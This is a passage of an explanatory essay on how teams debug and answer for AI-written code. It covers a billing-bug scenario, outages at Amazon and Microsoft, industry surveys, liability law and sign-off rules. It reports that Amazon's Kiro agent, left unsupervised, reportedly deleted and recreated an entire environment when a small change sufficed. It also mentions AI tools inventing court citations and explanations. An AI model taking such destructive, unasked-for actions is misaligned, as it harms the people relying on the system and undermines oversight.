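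Chen guesses that the few missing cents are a rounding error, so she lets the program accept differences of up to five cents, and the refunds go out. If she had known how the functions calculate the amounts, she would have ruled out rounding, because rounding two amounts to the nearest cent can lose at most one cent. The next night, customers who leave after two days have a charge of $1.94 and a refund of $28.00. Six cents are missing, so the program stops again. If she had allowed a difference of a dollar, the program would have run all month with the fault undetected.

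Once Chen finds the real cause, she has to predict what each fix will do. If she makes the refund function use actual days, charges and refunds will agree, but the monthly revenue report, which has its own copy of the 30, will match neither. If she puts 30 back in the charging function, all three will agree, but customers who cancel on 31 October will pay $31. The right choice depends on the contract, and Ana, who knew whom to ask in finance, has left.

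Even restarting the program requires knowing what it did before it stopped. If it had already paid ten of the 40 customers, running it again could pay those ten twice. To prevent the same failure, the team could define the length of a month in one place, write down where the rule comes from, and add a test for October with expected amounts taken from the contract. If the only record of the incident is "rounding error", it will mislead the next person who repairs the code.

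### Why familiar code is quicker to repair

For *Theory of Troubleshooting*, Starr and Storey (2026) interviewed 27 professional developers about how they find the cause of unexpected behaviour. They describe debugging as a loop in which a developer investigates until she believes she can explain what happened, changes the code, and investigates again if the change doesn't work. Chen went through this loop twice because her first explanation was wrong.

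Familiarity with code helps developers decide where to look first when it fails. One developer had struggled to set up a database before releasing a change. When the release failed, the developer checked the database first and saw the problem immediately, while a colleague started with the logs. The developer suspected the database because of the earlier struggle, and might have had no reason to if an agent had set it up.

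Starr and Storey support this with an older experiment by Vaithilingam and colleagues, in which 24 people programmed with or without GitHub Copilot. The tool saved about a minute on average, but three of the people using it failed to finish because debugging took too long. All 12 who tried to repair the generated code said this was harder because they hadn't written it. One "didn't have an initial intuition about where the bugs might be". The participants used an early version of Copilot, and newer tools make different mistakes, but a developer who didn't write the code would still lack that intuition.

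Experience can also mislead developers. One interviewed developer reported often solving the wrong problem because it resembled an earlier one, much as Chen mistook the missing cents for a rounding error. The same developer recommended changing one thing at a time to see whether it makes a difference, and others stressed questioning every assumption. This takes patience, which people lose as they get tired. Several developers described misreading code or overlooking an obvious fault after hours of confusion, so a long outage can make a second mistake more likely.

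Skilled debuggers also work more slowly when the reasons behind code are missing. In a study by Böhme and colleagues, which Starr and Storey summarise, 12 professional engineers spent a month on 27 real bugs. The engineers essentially agreed on the explanation for each bug, but found four very difficult to diagnose because no one had documented certain settings, functions or data structures. This difficulty is an effect of intent debt, which can occur in code that people wrote.

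The interviews are good evidence of how experienced developers think about troubleshooting, but they cannot show how much time familiarity saves. Starr and Storey relied on what participants remembered and did not watch them work. They also found some of them through Starr's social network.

### Taking over when something is already wrong

The psychologist Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described a similar problem in factories and aircraft. When a machine takes over the routine work, the operator mostly steps in when something has gone wrong. These are the hardest cases, so the operator needs more skill than usual but has had less practice.

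Bainbridge pointed to two kinds of knowledge that operators lose. One is long-term knowledge of how the process behaves. People build this knowledge by using it and seeing the results, and it becomes harder to recall if they rarely need it. The other is knowledge of what the process is doing right now. Operators who controlled a plant by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who takes over in an emergency has no time for this and must act on very little information.

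Chen had never worked out how the refund function calculated its amounts, and when the alarm went off she did not know what had changed in the billing code over the past month. She would have learned this by making the routine changes herself, but an agent had made them.

Bainbridge also noticed that the first people to supervise automated plants had often run them by hand, so they had skills that later operators would never acquire. Senior programmers who learned before AI tools may be in the same position. She concluded that the most reliable automated systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get little practice. By the same reasoning, a team whose AI-written code often fails would get plenty of practice, but the failures would affect its customers.

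The comparison has limits, because Bainbridge was writing about people who control a physical process as it runs. A pilot cannot stop an aircraft in mid-air to study it, but programmers can often restore the previous version of the software and look for the fault afterwards. This restoration, called a rollback, lets a team recover without understanding what went wrong. Rollbacks work best when the fault appears soon after the change that caused it. In October, rolling back the past week's changes would not have helped Chen, because the faulty change was a month old.

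### Amazon's outages in March 2026

In early March 2026, outages on Amazon's shopping website and app lasted almost six hours and left customers unable to buy things or see prices. The official explanation was a faulty software update, according to heise online's *AI coding tools caused outages at Amazon*.

The *Financial Times* then reported on a briefing note for an internal meeting about recent incidents. The note linked "Gen-AI assisted changes" to incidents with a "high blast radius", meaning that they affected a large part of the system. According to Tom's Hardware's *In wake of outage, Amazon calls upon senior engineers to address issues*, the note listed as a contributing factor that engineers were using generative AI before Amazon had settled on good practices and safeguards for it. The newspaper saw two versions of the note. The first identified AI-assisted changes as a factor in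 a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting, according to Fortune (2026). heise online relayed a report that Amazon would start requiring experienced staff to review AI-assisted code changes before approving them.

Amazon disputed much of this in a statement, saying that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In the incident that involved AI tools, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon nevertheless called the cause "unrelated to AI" because, it said, its systems had let a user's mistake spread further than it should have. It also denied reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

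Some of this disagreement may be about wording. If an "AI-assisted change" includes one that an engineer made by hand after asking an AI tool for advice, Amazon could truthfully deny that AI wrote the code. But the two accounts also conflict on how many incidents involved AI and on whether the sign-off rule existed. Outsiders cannot settle either point because Amazon has not published the note or the incident records. According to Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*, Amazon's spokesperson told The Register that the company still had no compelling evidence that incidents were more common with AI tools, but the company provided no data for an independent analysis.

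The wiki incident resembles Ana's, in which an agent took the thirty-day month from a help page. In both cases, someone acted on advice from an old or incomplete document without knowing the system well enough to notice the problem. But an engineer who had read the outdated wiki page directly might have made the same mistake. Requiring senior staff to review AI-assisted code might not have helped, since by Amazon's account the engineer was following advice and no AI had written the code. Where such a rule does apply, it would help with later repairs only if the reviewer learned how the change worked.

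### The environment that an agent rebuilt

In an earlier disputed case, in December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, let an AI coding tool called Kiro directly change the infrastructure behind a cost-calculation service. Kiro reportedly deleted and recreated an entire environment when a small change would have been enough, and the disruption took about 13 hours to resolve, according to the software company Tessl. A senior Amazon employee told the *Financial Times* that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", and described two outages as "small but entirely foreseeable", The Stack reported.

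Amazon blamed a misconfigured role (a set of access permissions) and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. GeekWire reported that the company acknowledged a limited disruption to a single service in one region. In its own post, Amazon said that no customers had enquired about the interruption and that the claim of a second event affecting AWS was "entirely false". It added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production, the live system that customers use.

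Amazon's explanation and the employee's can both be correct. The permissions made the deletion possible, and the engineers chose to let the agent act unsupervised. Neither explanation accounts for the 13 hours. The engineers may have spent most of that time working out what the agent had deleted, which would suggest a lack of understanding. Or they may have known within minutes and spent the rest of the time rebuilding it.

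### A fault that lay dormant at Microsoft

Microsoft says AI was not involved in its November 2026 outage, though the outage had many of the features people associate with AI-written code. Exchange Online, its email service, and the services that depend on it were down for 23 hours and 50 minutes from 16:20 UTC on 12 November. Some British hospitals cancelled operations. Microsoft called the cause "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI", according to International Business Times Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). Its final report also ruled out the use of AI tools, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026).

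The fault came from a Microsoft fix for the gateway servers that direct traffic to its online services. The company began installing the fix in July, and it ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. But under certain loads, it could make a server stop responding. Charles Lamanna, the executive who published Microsoft's account, explained in ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) that the problem was worse on newer machines with more processing cores, but the company had mostly tested weaker ones.

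About 15 hours before the Microsoft outage, traffic from the Teams chat service moved to the gateway that also handled email. Nearly 14 percent of that gateway's capacity was out of service for an unrelated reason. When US traffic reached its daily peak, servers began to fail. Automatic systems sent the failed servers' traffic to the remaining servers, which then failed too, until more than 80 percent were unresponsive. A separate fault let the failure spread worldwide, according to Rediff's *Why Microsoft took so long to recover from massive outage*.

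Lamanna said this rerouting happens often and normally keeps the service running. Bainbridge had warned that automatic control can hide a developing failure by compensating for it until the failure is beyond control. Microsoft's rerouting seems to be an example, although it also prevents many outages.

According to the published times, Microsoft had established by 19:20, three hours into the outage, that the problem was the number of unavailable servers and not a spike in traffic. Engineers reversed the faulty change on part of the capacity about 12 hours later. Restoring the services took almost nine more hours.

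A missing mental model could have lengthened the first two stages. Recovery took longer because Microsoft had to identify a defect that had gone unnoticed for months, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026). Engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages across 11 chats and struggled to keep a clear picture, even with senior staff involved, because diagnostic information was scattered, according to an internal memo described in Business Today's *Microsoft sets 1 hour recovery goal after historic outage raises questions*. But the engineers may have understood the gateway well and lacked only the data to see what it was doing.

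Much of the remaining time went on mechanical work that engineers would have had to do even if they had understood the fault perfectly. They took each server out of service, restarted it, installed the repair, restarted it again and put it back. Servers that returned too early failed again under the waiting traffic.

The fault appeared only when traffic, hardware and reduced capacity combined in an unusual way, and whoever wrote the fix could easily have missed that. Months of normal operation, passing tests and a slow diagnosis therefore do not show that AI wrote the code or that people had stopped understanding it. Microsoft sells AI tools and has an interest in saying that AI was not involved, but none of the published details contradict that claim.

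TechRadar's *Your cloud vendors are shipping AI-generated code. More outages are coming* makes the opposite inference. The article, written by a co-founder of the software company APIContext, describes large outages in late 2025 as a preview of what AI-written code will do. One was at the internet company Cloudflare, though the article notes that no one had classified it as an AI coding failure. Such outages show that untested conditions can bring down a large service. Concluding that AI will make them more common also requires evidence that AI-written code fails this way more often than other code.

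### Surveys of failures linked to AI code

Two surveys from 2026 seem to show this. New Relic, which sells system-monitoring software, published one in June, and Express Computer's *New Relic report reveals AI-generated code grades higher in review* (2026) gives the details. Undo, a debugging company, carried out the other in July and August, and Stokel-Walker's *AI code causes real world production outages* (2026) covers it.

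| | New Relic | Undo |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | 200 technology managers and executives at larger US companies that use AI to develop software | 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies with mission-critical software |
| Failures in the past six months | 82% had at least one production failure tied to AI-generated code | 81% had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools |
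| Who judged that AI was involved | The respondents | The respondents |

The summary above Stokel-Walker's article turns Undo's figure into "four in five organizations" that had outages "as a result of AI code", which is stronger than what the leaders reported. A failure can be linked to an AI tool because the tool wrote the faulty line, gave bad advice, or was used somewhere in the same change. Neither survey, as reported, included an independent check of what caused the failures.

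Even if respondents answered accurately, the surveys would not show that AI-written code is worse. Two thirds of New Relic's respondents said that AI wrote or substantially reworked 51 to 75 percent of their weekly code. Suppose AI writes 60 percent of one company's code, and that code is exactly as likely to fail as human-written code. If the company has two failures in six months, the chance that both come from human-written code is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent, so the chance that at least one comes from AI-written code is 84 percent, about what both surveys found. With five failures, that chance would be 99 percent.

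A comparison of failure rates would be more informative. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* (2026) reports a New Relic study's claim that AI-written code causes close to twice as many critical problems in operation as human-written code that colleagues have reviewed. But the article gives no incident counts to support this, and managers' estimates are a poor substitute for them.

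Respondents to Undo's survey said that 35 percent of AI-generated code reached production before engineers fully understood it, and that engineers spent 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code. Stokel-Walker attributes the debugging time largely to the lack of understanding. The survey cannot establish this, because unfamiliar code, faulty code and complex old systems can all take a long time to debug. It is also unclear how the respondents, who were senior leaders, would know what share of the code their engineers had fully understood.

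Undo also reported that 93 percent of leaders had seen an AI hallucination lead to a wrong diagnosis. A team that doesn't know its code will have trouble rejecting a plausible but false explanation, which matters if it plans to have AI repair the code. But the figure doesn't measure how often this happened, or how often AI found the right cause.

New Relic argues that the engineers who respond to failures have increasingly neither written nor read the code involved, and that reading source code is no longer a sustainable way to understand a system, according to @IT's *「AIが書いたコードは人間より優秀」――だが本番で壊れる、なぜか？* (2026). The first claim is plausible and closer to cognitive debt. The second is also an argument for buying monitoring software, and New Relic announced a monitoring product for AI coding on the day it presented the Japanese edition of the survey, according to クラウド Watch's *New Relic、AIコーディングの実態と課題を明らかにした最新調査レポートを発表*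 (2026).

The survey answers may still be true despite the sponsors' interests. Many companies have probably had failures involving AI-written code, and good monitoring and debugging tools help find faults. But the surveys cannot show how many of these failures would have happened anyway or how much longer they lasted because no one understood the code.

### Separating lost understanding from poor code

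Poor code and lost understanding can each lengthen an outage, and a system may have both. Tangled code with no useful logs slows down anyone diagnosing a fault, while lost understanding slows down only the people who don't understand the code. The clearest way to separate the two effects would be to have people who understand the same code to different degrees diagnose the same fault.

Suppose researchers randomly divide a company's engineers into two groups, and only one group works through the billing code beforehand. The researchers then plant the same fault for both groups and time each step. If the prepared engineers find it in 20 minutes and the others need two hours, the extra 100 minutes come from the difference in understanding, because the code is identical. If both groups need two hours, the code or the monitoring is probably the problem. The fault-finding experiment by Oertel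 and colleagues suggests that understanding does shorten the search. Participants needed about half as long per fault in chatbot code they had worked on as in code they hadn't seen, though they were searching single short methods and had no customers waiting for a fix.

Records of real outages could also provide evidence if a company noted, before an outage, who could explain each part of its system. Asking afterwards who understood the code is less reliable, because a fault often seems obvious once someone has found it. For each outage, the company would need to record when it noticed the failure, located the fault, settled on the right explanation and restored service. Lost understanding would be a likely cause if engineers spent hours on wrong explanations, if a first fix caused a second failure, and if the work sped up once someone who knew the code joined.

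The company would then have to compare many outages of similar severity, including some in human-written code that no one could explain and some in AI-written code that someone could explain. If outages lasted longer in unexplained code regardless of who or what wrote it, lack of understanding would be a better explanation than AI authorship.

Starr and Storey argue that if a team's troubleshooting takes longer over time, the team may be losing its understanding of the system. Troubleshooting time is easier to track than understanding, but it can also rise because the system has grown or because better tests catch the easy faults before release and leave only the hard ones.

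## Who is responsible when no one can explain the output?

Responsibility for an AI-generated output that no one can explain usually falls on several people and the organisation that used it. A court can often decide who has to pay even if no one can explain the output, by looking at what the organisation promised or sold. Deciding who deserves blame is harder, since the person whose name is on the work may have had little chance to check it.

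### Six parties to one overcharge

Suppose again that the contract in the billing example caps the monthly charge at $30. Fifty customers cancel on 31 July, and Ana's function charges each of them $31.

| | What they knew | What they controlled | What they had promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, who requested the function | It worked for a June date | The prompt, the tests, and whether to submit the code | To deliver the function that finance had asked for |
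| Ben, the reviewer | The code was tidy and the tests passed | Whether to approve it or ask a question | To check changes before approving them |
| The manager | Reviewers had a growing queue | Deadlines and workloads | To deliver new features on time |
| The company | The terms of its contract | Staff, tools and procedures | To charge no more than $30 a month |
| The AI vendor | How its model performs in general | The model and its safeguards | Very little about whether the code is correct |
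| The customer | The contract and the final charge | Whether to complain afterwards | To pay what the contract requires |

The information needed to prevent the overcharge was split between Ana, who had the code, and the finance department, which knew the contract. Ana had never checked the contract, and no one in finance had ever seen the code.

Being responsible for the overcharge can mean causing it, being to blame for it, owing an explanation or having to pay. Ana and Ben both helped cause it, since the code would not have gone live if she had held it back or he had refused it. Whether they are to blame depends on what they could reasonably have done. A call to finance would have taken Ana five minutes. Ben had eight other pull requests waiting, so it is less clear whether he is to blame. The manager never touched the code, but if she knew reviewers couldn't keep up, she may be more to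 blame than Ben.

The company owes its customers an explanation even after Ana leaves, when it may be unable to give one. The head of West Midlands Police similarly could not tell parliament where the invented football match had come from, because no one had told him about Copilot. The company must also return the $50, even if none of its employees did anything wrong.

### Many hands

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described how responsibility for computer systems is spread across many people in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). She took the phrase "many hands" from political theory, where it refers to government decisions that pass through so many officials that no one seems answerable for the result. One of her examples is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Faulty software, missing safety hardware, poor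 testing and a slow response to early reports all contributed to the accidents.

Nissenbaum observed that the people closest to an accident are often not those who made the important decisions. She named three other obstacles to accountability: treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software while refusing liability for it. She still held that several people can each be fully to blame for their own part. She wanted software producers to pay for the harm their products cause, even when no one can prove carelessness, so that they would have a reason to take more care.

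Her account fits the overcharge well. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) calls AI an "exacerbated case" of many hands, because so many people influence how a system behaves that it is very hard to trace responsibility fairly to individuals. In the billing example, AI adds the vendor and the author of the help page the agent read to the people involved. But there are still only a few people to ask, and the company could work out what most of them did if it had kept the agent's session log and the review record.

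### A responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias made the stronger claim that sometimes no one can fairly be held responsible. He argued from the principle that people are responsible for a machine's actions only if they know enough about how it will behave and have enough control over it. The operator of an ordinary machine meets this condition because the manufacturer can say what the machine will do. But a machine that learns during use can change its own behaviour, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict it. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot fill.

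Ana's function does not fit this argument very well. She could not have predicted that the model would write 30, but the function didn't change once it was written. It gives the same charge for the same dates every time, and she could read it before anyone used it. Any loss of control ended when the agent stopped writing and she had to decide whether to submit the result.

The argument fits better when an agent acts on a live system without anyone checking each step, as when Amazon's tool Kiro reportedly deleted an entire environment. Even then, someone gave the agent permission to delete things. Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, similarly argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that whether a responsibility gap appears depends on how people choose to design and use machines, and that the machines' complexity doesn't determine this.

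On this view, the company's mistake was to send bills from code that no one could explain. It could know that such code might contain errors without foreseeing the thirty-day error. A person who signs a contract without reading it is in much the same position, because she chose to sign even though she cannot say what she agreed to.

This reply is convincing for the company, which could have kept the old billing code until someone had checked the new one. It is less convincing for individual employees. Ana chose to rely on the function, but her manager had set a deadline that made checking it difficult. A careful check may also miss some errors. If Ana had called finance and finance had wrongly confirmed the thirty-day rule, she would not be to blame for the overcharge, though the company would still have to return the money.

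### The nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warned about the opposite mistake of blaming someone who had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compared such a person to the crumple zone of a car, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technology and the organisation behind it at the expense of the nearest human operator. Her cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Public accounts of both stressed the operators' errors, although the automated systems had also given the operators confusing information.

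Ben could easily end up in this position because his name is on the approval. Suppose a proper review takes 45 minutes. His nine pull requests, including Ana's, would take 6 hours and 45 minutes, nearly his whole working day. If his manager also expects him to write code that day, he cannot review them all properly. An incident report that gives "inadequate review" as the cause would be accurate, but it would leave out that he didn't have enough time.

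Elish's idea does not excuse every reviewer. If Ben had the time and authority to ask about the number 30 and didn't bother, he deserves some of the blame. To apply her idea fairly, the company has to find out what control he had in practice, which a record of who clicked "approve" does not show.

### Accepting responsibility without understanding

Some practitioners knowingly accept responsibility for things they do not understand. In *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?*, Van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls (2026) report a 90-minute discussion with 22 people at a software conference in Germany in July 2026. They describe cognitive debt as accepting, consciously or gradually, that one does not fully understand parts of a system one is responsible for.

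The participants agreed that a human must always be accountable. One said that the explanation should never be "the AI did it", because the person giving it was responsible for checking the output and deciding to release it. Another took a lawyer's view and wanted "one human who is accountable and who I can punish". The second demand, unlike the first, can be met by naming someone who never examined the output.

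Participants were willing to accept an output they did not fully understand if they could estimate how much damage it might do. One thought people could still be responsible for a component without knowing how it worked inside, as long as it was self-contained and they could measure its behaviour from outside. Ana's function looked like such a component, but its charges would have looked wrong only to someone who knew the contract, and the refund function depended on the same rule.

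Several participants compared AI to a subcontractor. The comparison is useful for deciding how much to check, but a company can ask a human subcontractor to explain a choice, and a contract can make the subcontractor pay for faulty work. A developer who asks an AI model to explain a choice may get only an invented reason, and vendors' standard terms put most of the risk on the user.

Another participant doubted that people would accept a single person as accountable for a huge system, and saw two alternatives. Either the AI vendor pays for the damage, or the company employs enough staff to oversee the system. Storey similarly argues that accountability depends on what a team's members understand between them.

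Van Heesch and colleagues also describe "fly-by approval". When an agent repeatedly asks for confirmation, people start to agree automatically, as they do with cookie notices. The record then shows that a person approved every step, although no one thought about any of them.

The discussion is good evidence that experienced people hold these views, but it cannot show how common they are. The participants came from one conference whose attendees tend to think carefully about software design. Of the 18 who completed a questionnaire, 12 held academic posts. The researchers also did not record who said what, so a few talkative people may have shaped the apparent consensus.

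### Paying without an explanation

The customers who paid $31 can get a refund by pointing to the contract and the bill. They do not need to know why the function used 30, and the company must return the difference whoever or whatever calculated it. An employer is usually liable too when an employee's mistake at work harms someone else, so customers are unlikely to make a claim against Ana or Ben.

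Under California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot avoid liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The injured person still has to prove the case, and the defendant can still argue that something else caused the harm or that no one could have foreseen it.

The European Union has gone further for some kinds of harm. Its 2024 *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive (EU) 2024/2853) counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof that they were careless. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026.

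The directive would not help the overcharged customers, because it covers death, injury, and damage to private property or data. Its recitals, the explanatory notes before the articles, exclude purely financial losses. They also exclude information, so a company that lost money because an AI-written market report was wrong could not use the directive either. Anyone with such losses has to rely on contracts, professional duties or negligence law.

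Suppose instead that an agent wrote the charging software for a home battery, and the battery catches fire during normal use and damages a family's kitchen. The family has to prove that the battery was defective, that the defect caused the fire, and that the fire caused the damage. The directive makes this easier in several ways.

- If the family presents enough evidence to make its claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence, such as code, test results and session logs.
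- If the manufacturer does not hand it over, the court presumes that the battery was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction during normal use caused the damage. A battery that catches fire while charging would probably qualify.
- If the evidence is still too technical for the family to prove its case, the court can presume a defect or its link to the fire once the family shows that it is likely.

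The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions, but it may need someone who can explain the software, so not understanding its own code puts it in a weaker position. It can also escape liability if the defect was impossible to discover, but the test under the directive is the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time, not whether the manufacturer's own engineers had read the code.

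Court-ordered disclosure has limits when no one recorded any reasons. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), a law firm's summary of the German version, explains that defendants may have to create documents by compiling existing information. A manufacturer could compile its session logs and tests, but not a reason that no one ever had. German courts can also order suppliers and software providers to disclose evidence, even if no one is suing them. A family might therefore obtain records from the AI tool's vendor, though vendors can refuse to reveal trade secrets.

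The rules will also differ between countries, because each member state must write the directive into its own law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), another law firm's summary, found that with less than four months left before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Germany published its law in October. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that might make it easier for injured people to rely on the presumptions about technical evidence, and courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this.

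### What AI vendors promise

A company that has compensated its customers may want its AI vendor to cover the loss. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools and found that vendors generally give users the rights to the output and leave them responsible for checking it. OpenAI's terms require users to evaluate the output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate. GitHub's terms for Copilot make users responsible for ensuring that its suggestions don't break the law or infringe anyone's rights.

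Some terms also limit what users can recover, or require them to cover the vendor's losses. Anthropic's consumer terms cap its total liability at the amount the user paid or $100, whichever is greater. If the payments that count towards the cap came to $240 and a fault cost the user $5,000, the user could claim at most $240 under that clause. Replit, which sells an online programming tool, requires users to compensate it for losses from their use of its platform.

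OpenAI offers business customers some protection against claims over the output, but not if they disabled or ignored relevant safety features. So the protection may depend on how carefully the customer's staff used the tool.

Treude argues that these contracts treat anything an agent does as the user's own action. This makes sense when a programmer accepts one line at a time, but less so when an agent edits many files with little supervision. He also notes that developers may see the terms only when they create an account, so they may not know what their employer has agreed to check.

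The comparison covers published terms as they stood in February 2026. Large companies may negotiate better ones, and courts do not always enforce every clause. A liability limit in a contract between the vendor and the battery manufacturer would not bind the family with the damaged kitchen. Under the directive, no contract can limit a liable company's responsibility to the injured person. But if the AI tool only wrote the code and is not part of the battery, its vendor may not count as a manufacturer of any part of the product.

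### Signing a court document

In some professions, signing a document already carries a duty to check it. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court document certifies that its legal arguments are justified to the best of her knowledge, after a reasonable inquiry. She may use any tool for research, but she must check the result before she signs.

The leading case on citations invented by AI is *Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal court in New York decided in June 2023. A passenger was suing the airline over a knee injury, and his lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for research. It produced six court decisions that did not exist. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing that cited them. LoDuca had not read any of the cases. When the airline's lawyers and the judge could not find the decisions,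 both lawyers at first stood by them.

Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000 and ordered them to write to the judges ChatGPT had named as authors of the invented decisions. He wrote that there was nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool. He based the penalty partly on how the lawyers behaved after others questioned the cases.

The court could punish LoDuca because he had signed the filing, but having to sign did not make him read the cases. The penalty also had a limited effect on other lawyers. By November 2025, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had collected more than 500 cases worldwide in which a court dealt with material invented by AI. That count includes people who represented themselves and cases that ended without a penalty, and it leaves out any lawyers who now check their citations because they fear a fine. Still, it shows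 that many people kept signing documents they had not checked, even though checking whether a case exists takes only a few minutes.

### Documenting a bank's models

Rules for banks come closer to requiring an explanation. Banks use mathematical models to set prices and estimate losses, and a model that few people understand can be expensive when it is wrong. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, set out its expectations in *Model risk management principles for banks*. The principles took effect in May 2024 and apply to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need.

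A bank should document a model well enough for an independent person with the right expertise to understand how it works and what its main assumptions and limitations are. People who did not build the model should validate it, and the bank should make a named senior manager responsible for the whole system of checks. Ana's function is probably too simple to count as a model. The 12 percent growth forecast in the market report might count if a bank used it for lending, and the bank would then have to say where the figure came from.

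These expectations resemble earlier US guidance. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and another bank regulator called for "effective challenge" of models, meaning critical analysis by informed people independent enough to be objective. They said this depends on incentives, competence and influence. Someone who challenges a model needs a reason to look for faults, enough knowledge to recognise them, and enough standing to make the bank act.

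If Ben's bonus depends on how much code he merges, he has little incentive to challenge Ana's code. He cannot judge the thirty-day rule if he has never seen the contract, and he lacks influence if his manager can approve the change over his objection. Documentation can also become a formality, especially if an AI model writes it.

### Submitting code to LLVM and Linux

Open-source projects often receive code from strangers, and the volunteers who review it then have to maintain it. The LLVM project, which makes tools for building compilers, allows contributors to use AI but holds them fully accountable for what they submit. They must read all AI-generated code themselves before asking anyone to review it, and be able to answer questions about it during the review. The policy is partly meant to protect reviewers' time.

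The rules for Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, require every contribution to include a line beginning "Signed-off-by", in which a person certifies that they have the right to submit the code. An AI agent must not add this line. The human submitter must review the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the licence and take full responsibility for it.

| | LLVM | Linux |
|---|---|---|
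| Who answers for the code | The contributor | The human submitter |
| What the person must do first | Read and review it | Review it and check the licence |
| How others can test understanding | They ask questions during review | Maintainers can ask for a fuller explanation |
| What the signature itself certifies | No separate signature | The right to submit the code |

The Linux signature therefore doesn't show whether the person understands the code. It covers ownership, because the project introduced it long before AI tools to track where code came from. Someone could sign truthfully without being able to explain a single line. The project has to rely on the duty to review and the maintainers' questions to check understanding.

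LLVM's rule is easier to test, because a reviewer can ask why the function uses 30 and reject the change if the contributor has no answer. The rule still depends on reviewers asking, and a contributor can paste the question into a chatbot and send back its reply. Neither project can discipline a stranger the way an employer can, but both can refuse the code. A company under pressure to release a feature may find it harder to refuse.

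### What a signature can secure

Many companies rely on a sign-off for AI-written code. Amazon reportedly planned to have its senior engineers sign off, though it denied this. When someone signs off, others know whom to ask about the code, and the person who signs may be more careful. But her signature shows that she understands the code only if the company checks, before she signs, that she can explain it.

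Some practitioners therefore want a comprehension gate, where the team accepts a change only after a named person shows they can explain it. One of them, quoted by Tavantzis and colleagues, expects the author to explain how the code works in normal use, how it can fail, and why they chose that approach. In June, Ana could have explained how the code worked in normal use. To explain how it could fail, she might have tried a month with 31 days, and to explain why she chose that approach, she would have gone to finance.

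Programmers have reasons to be careful besides formal rules. *Understanding the Building Blocks of Accountability in Software Engineering* (2024), an interview study, distinguishes accountability that organisations impose, for example through performance reviews and promotions, from accountability that grows within a team through colleagues' expectations, shared standards and concern for reputation. A new box on the approval form will probably not change much if no one on Ana's team ever asks why code is the way it is. If her colleagues regularly ask each other, she will expect the question and prepare for it.

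The signatory also needs time to review. At the company studied by He and colleagues, the average active developer opened about 44 pull requests a month in April 2026. If each developer also reviewed 44, at 45 minutes each, reviewing would take 33 hours a month, about a fifth of a 160-hour working month. At the early 2025 rate of 21 pull requests a month, it would have taken about 16 hours. The 45 minutes is an assumption, and many small changes need much less. But if a company doubles its output and still gives reviewers only 16 hours, it halves the average time for each review, regardless of what is written on the form.

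Signatories need a way to find out what they are signing for, as well as time to do it. Ben needs the session log that shows where the agent got the number 30, and either the contract or someone in finance who can answer questions about it. He also needs the authority to refuse. If his manager would merge the change anyway, or penalize him for delaying it, his signature only shows that he gave in. A company can check whether reviewers have this authority by asking what happened the last time one refused.

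Even then, one person may be unable to vouch for everything. The company could ask someone in finance to confirm that the expected charges follow the contract, Ana to confirm that the code produces those charges, and the manager to confirm that Ben had time to check. Each would then sign for something they know and control, and the company would know whom to ask first if another customer received a $31 bill.

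## Do people still need to understand the code if AI can explain and repair it?

People can leave much AI-written code unread if they have a precise definition of what it should do and a reliable way to check the code against that definition. Someone still has to understand the definition, because code can meet it and still do the wrong thing. In May 2026, one engineer used AI to translate more than half a million lines of code in eleven days. His account shows how far such checks can replace reading and what kinds of faults they miss.

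### The case for leaving code unread

Many programmers distrusted early compilers, but few now read the instructions that a compiler produces from their code. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build coding agents, and one of them expected people to come to trust AI in the same way. At this person's organisation, AI-generated code had grown from about four million lines a year to a projected 15 million a month, far more than its staff could read. New Relic similarly calls reading source code unsustainable.

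Learning code in advance can also be wasted effort. Many functions never need a change, and when one does, an AI model can explain it in seconds. An agent can repair a function that fails, or replace one that is too tangled to repair. Tests can catch mistakes that a tired reviewer would miss.

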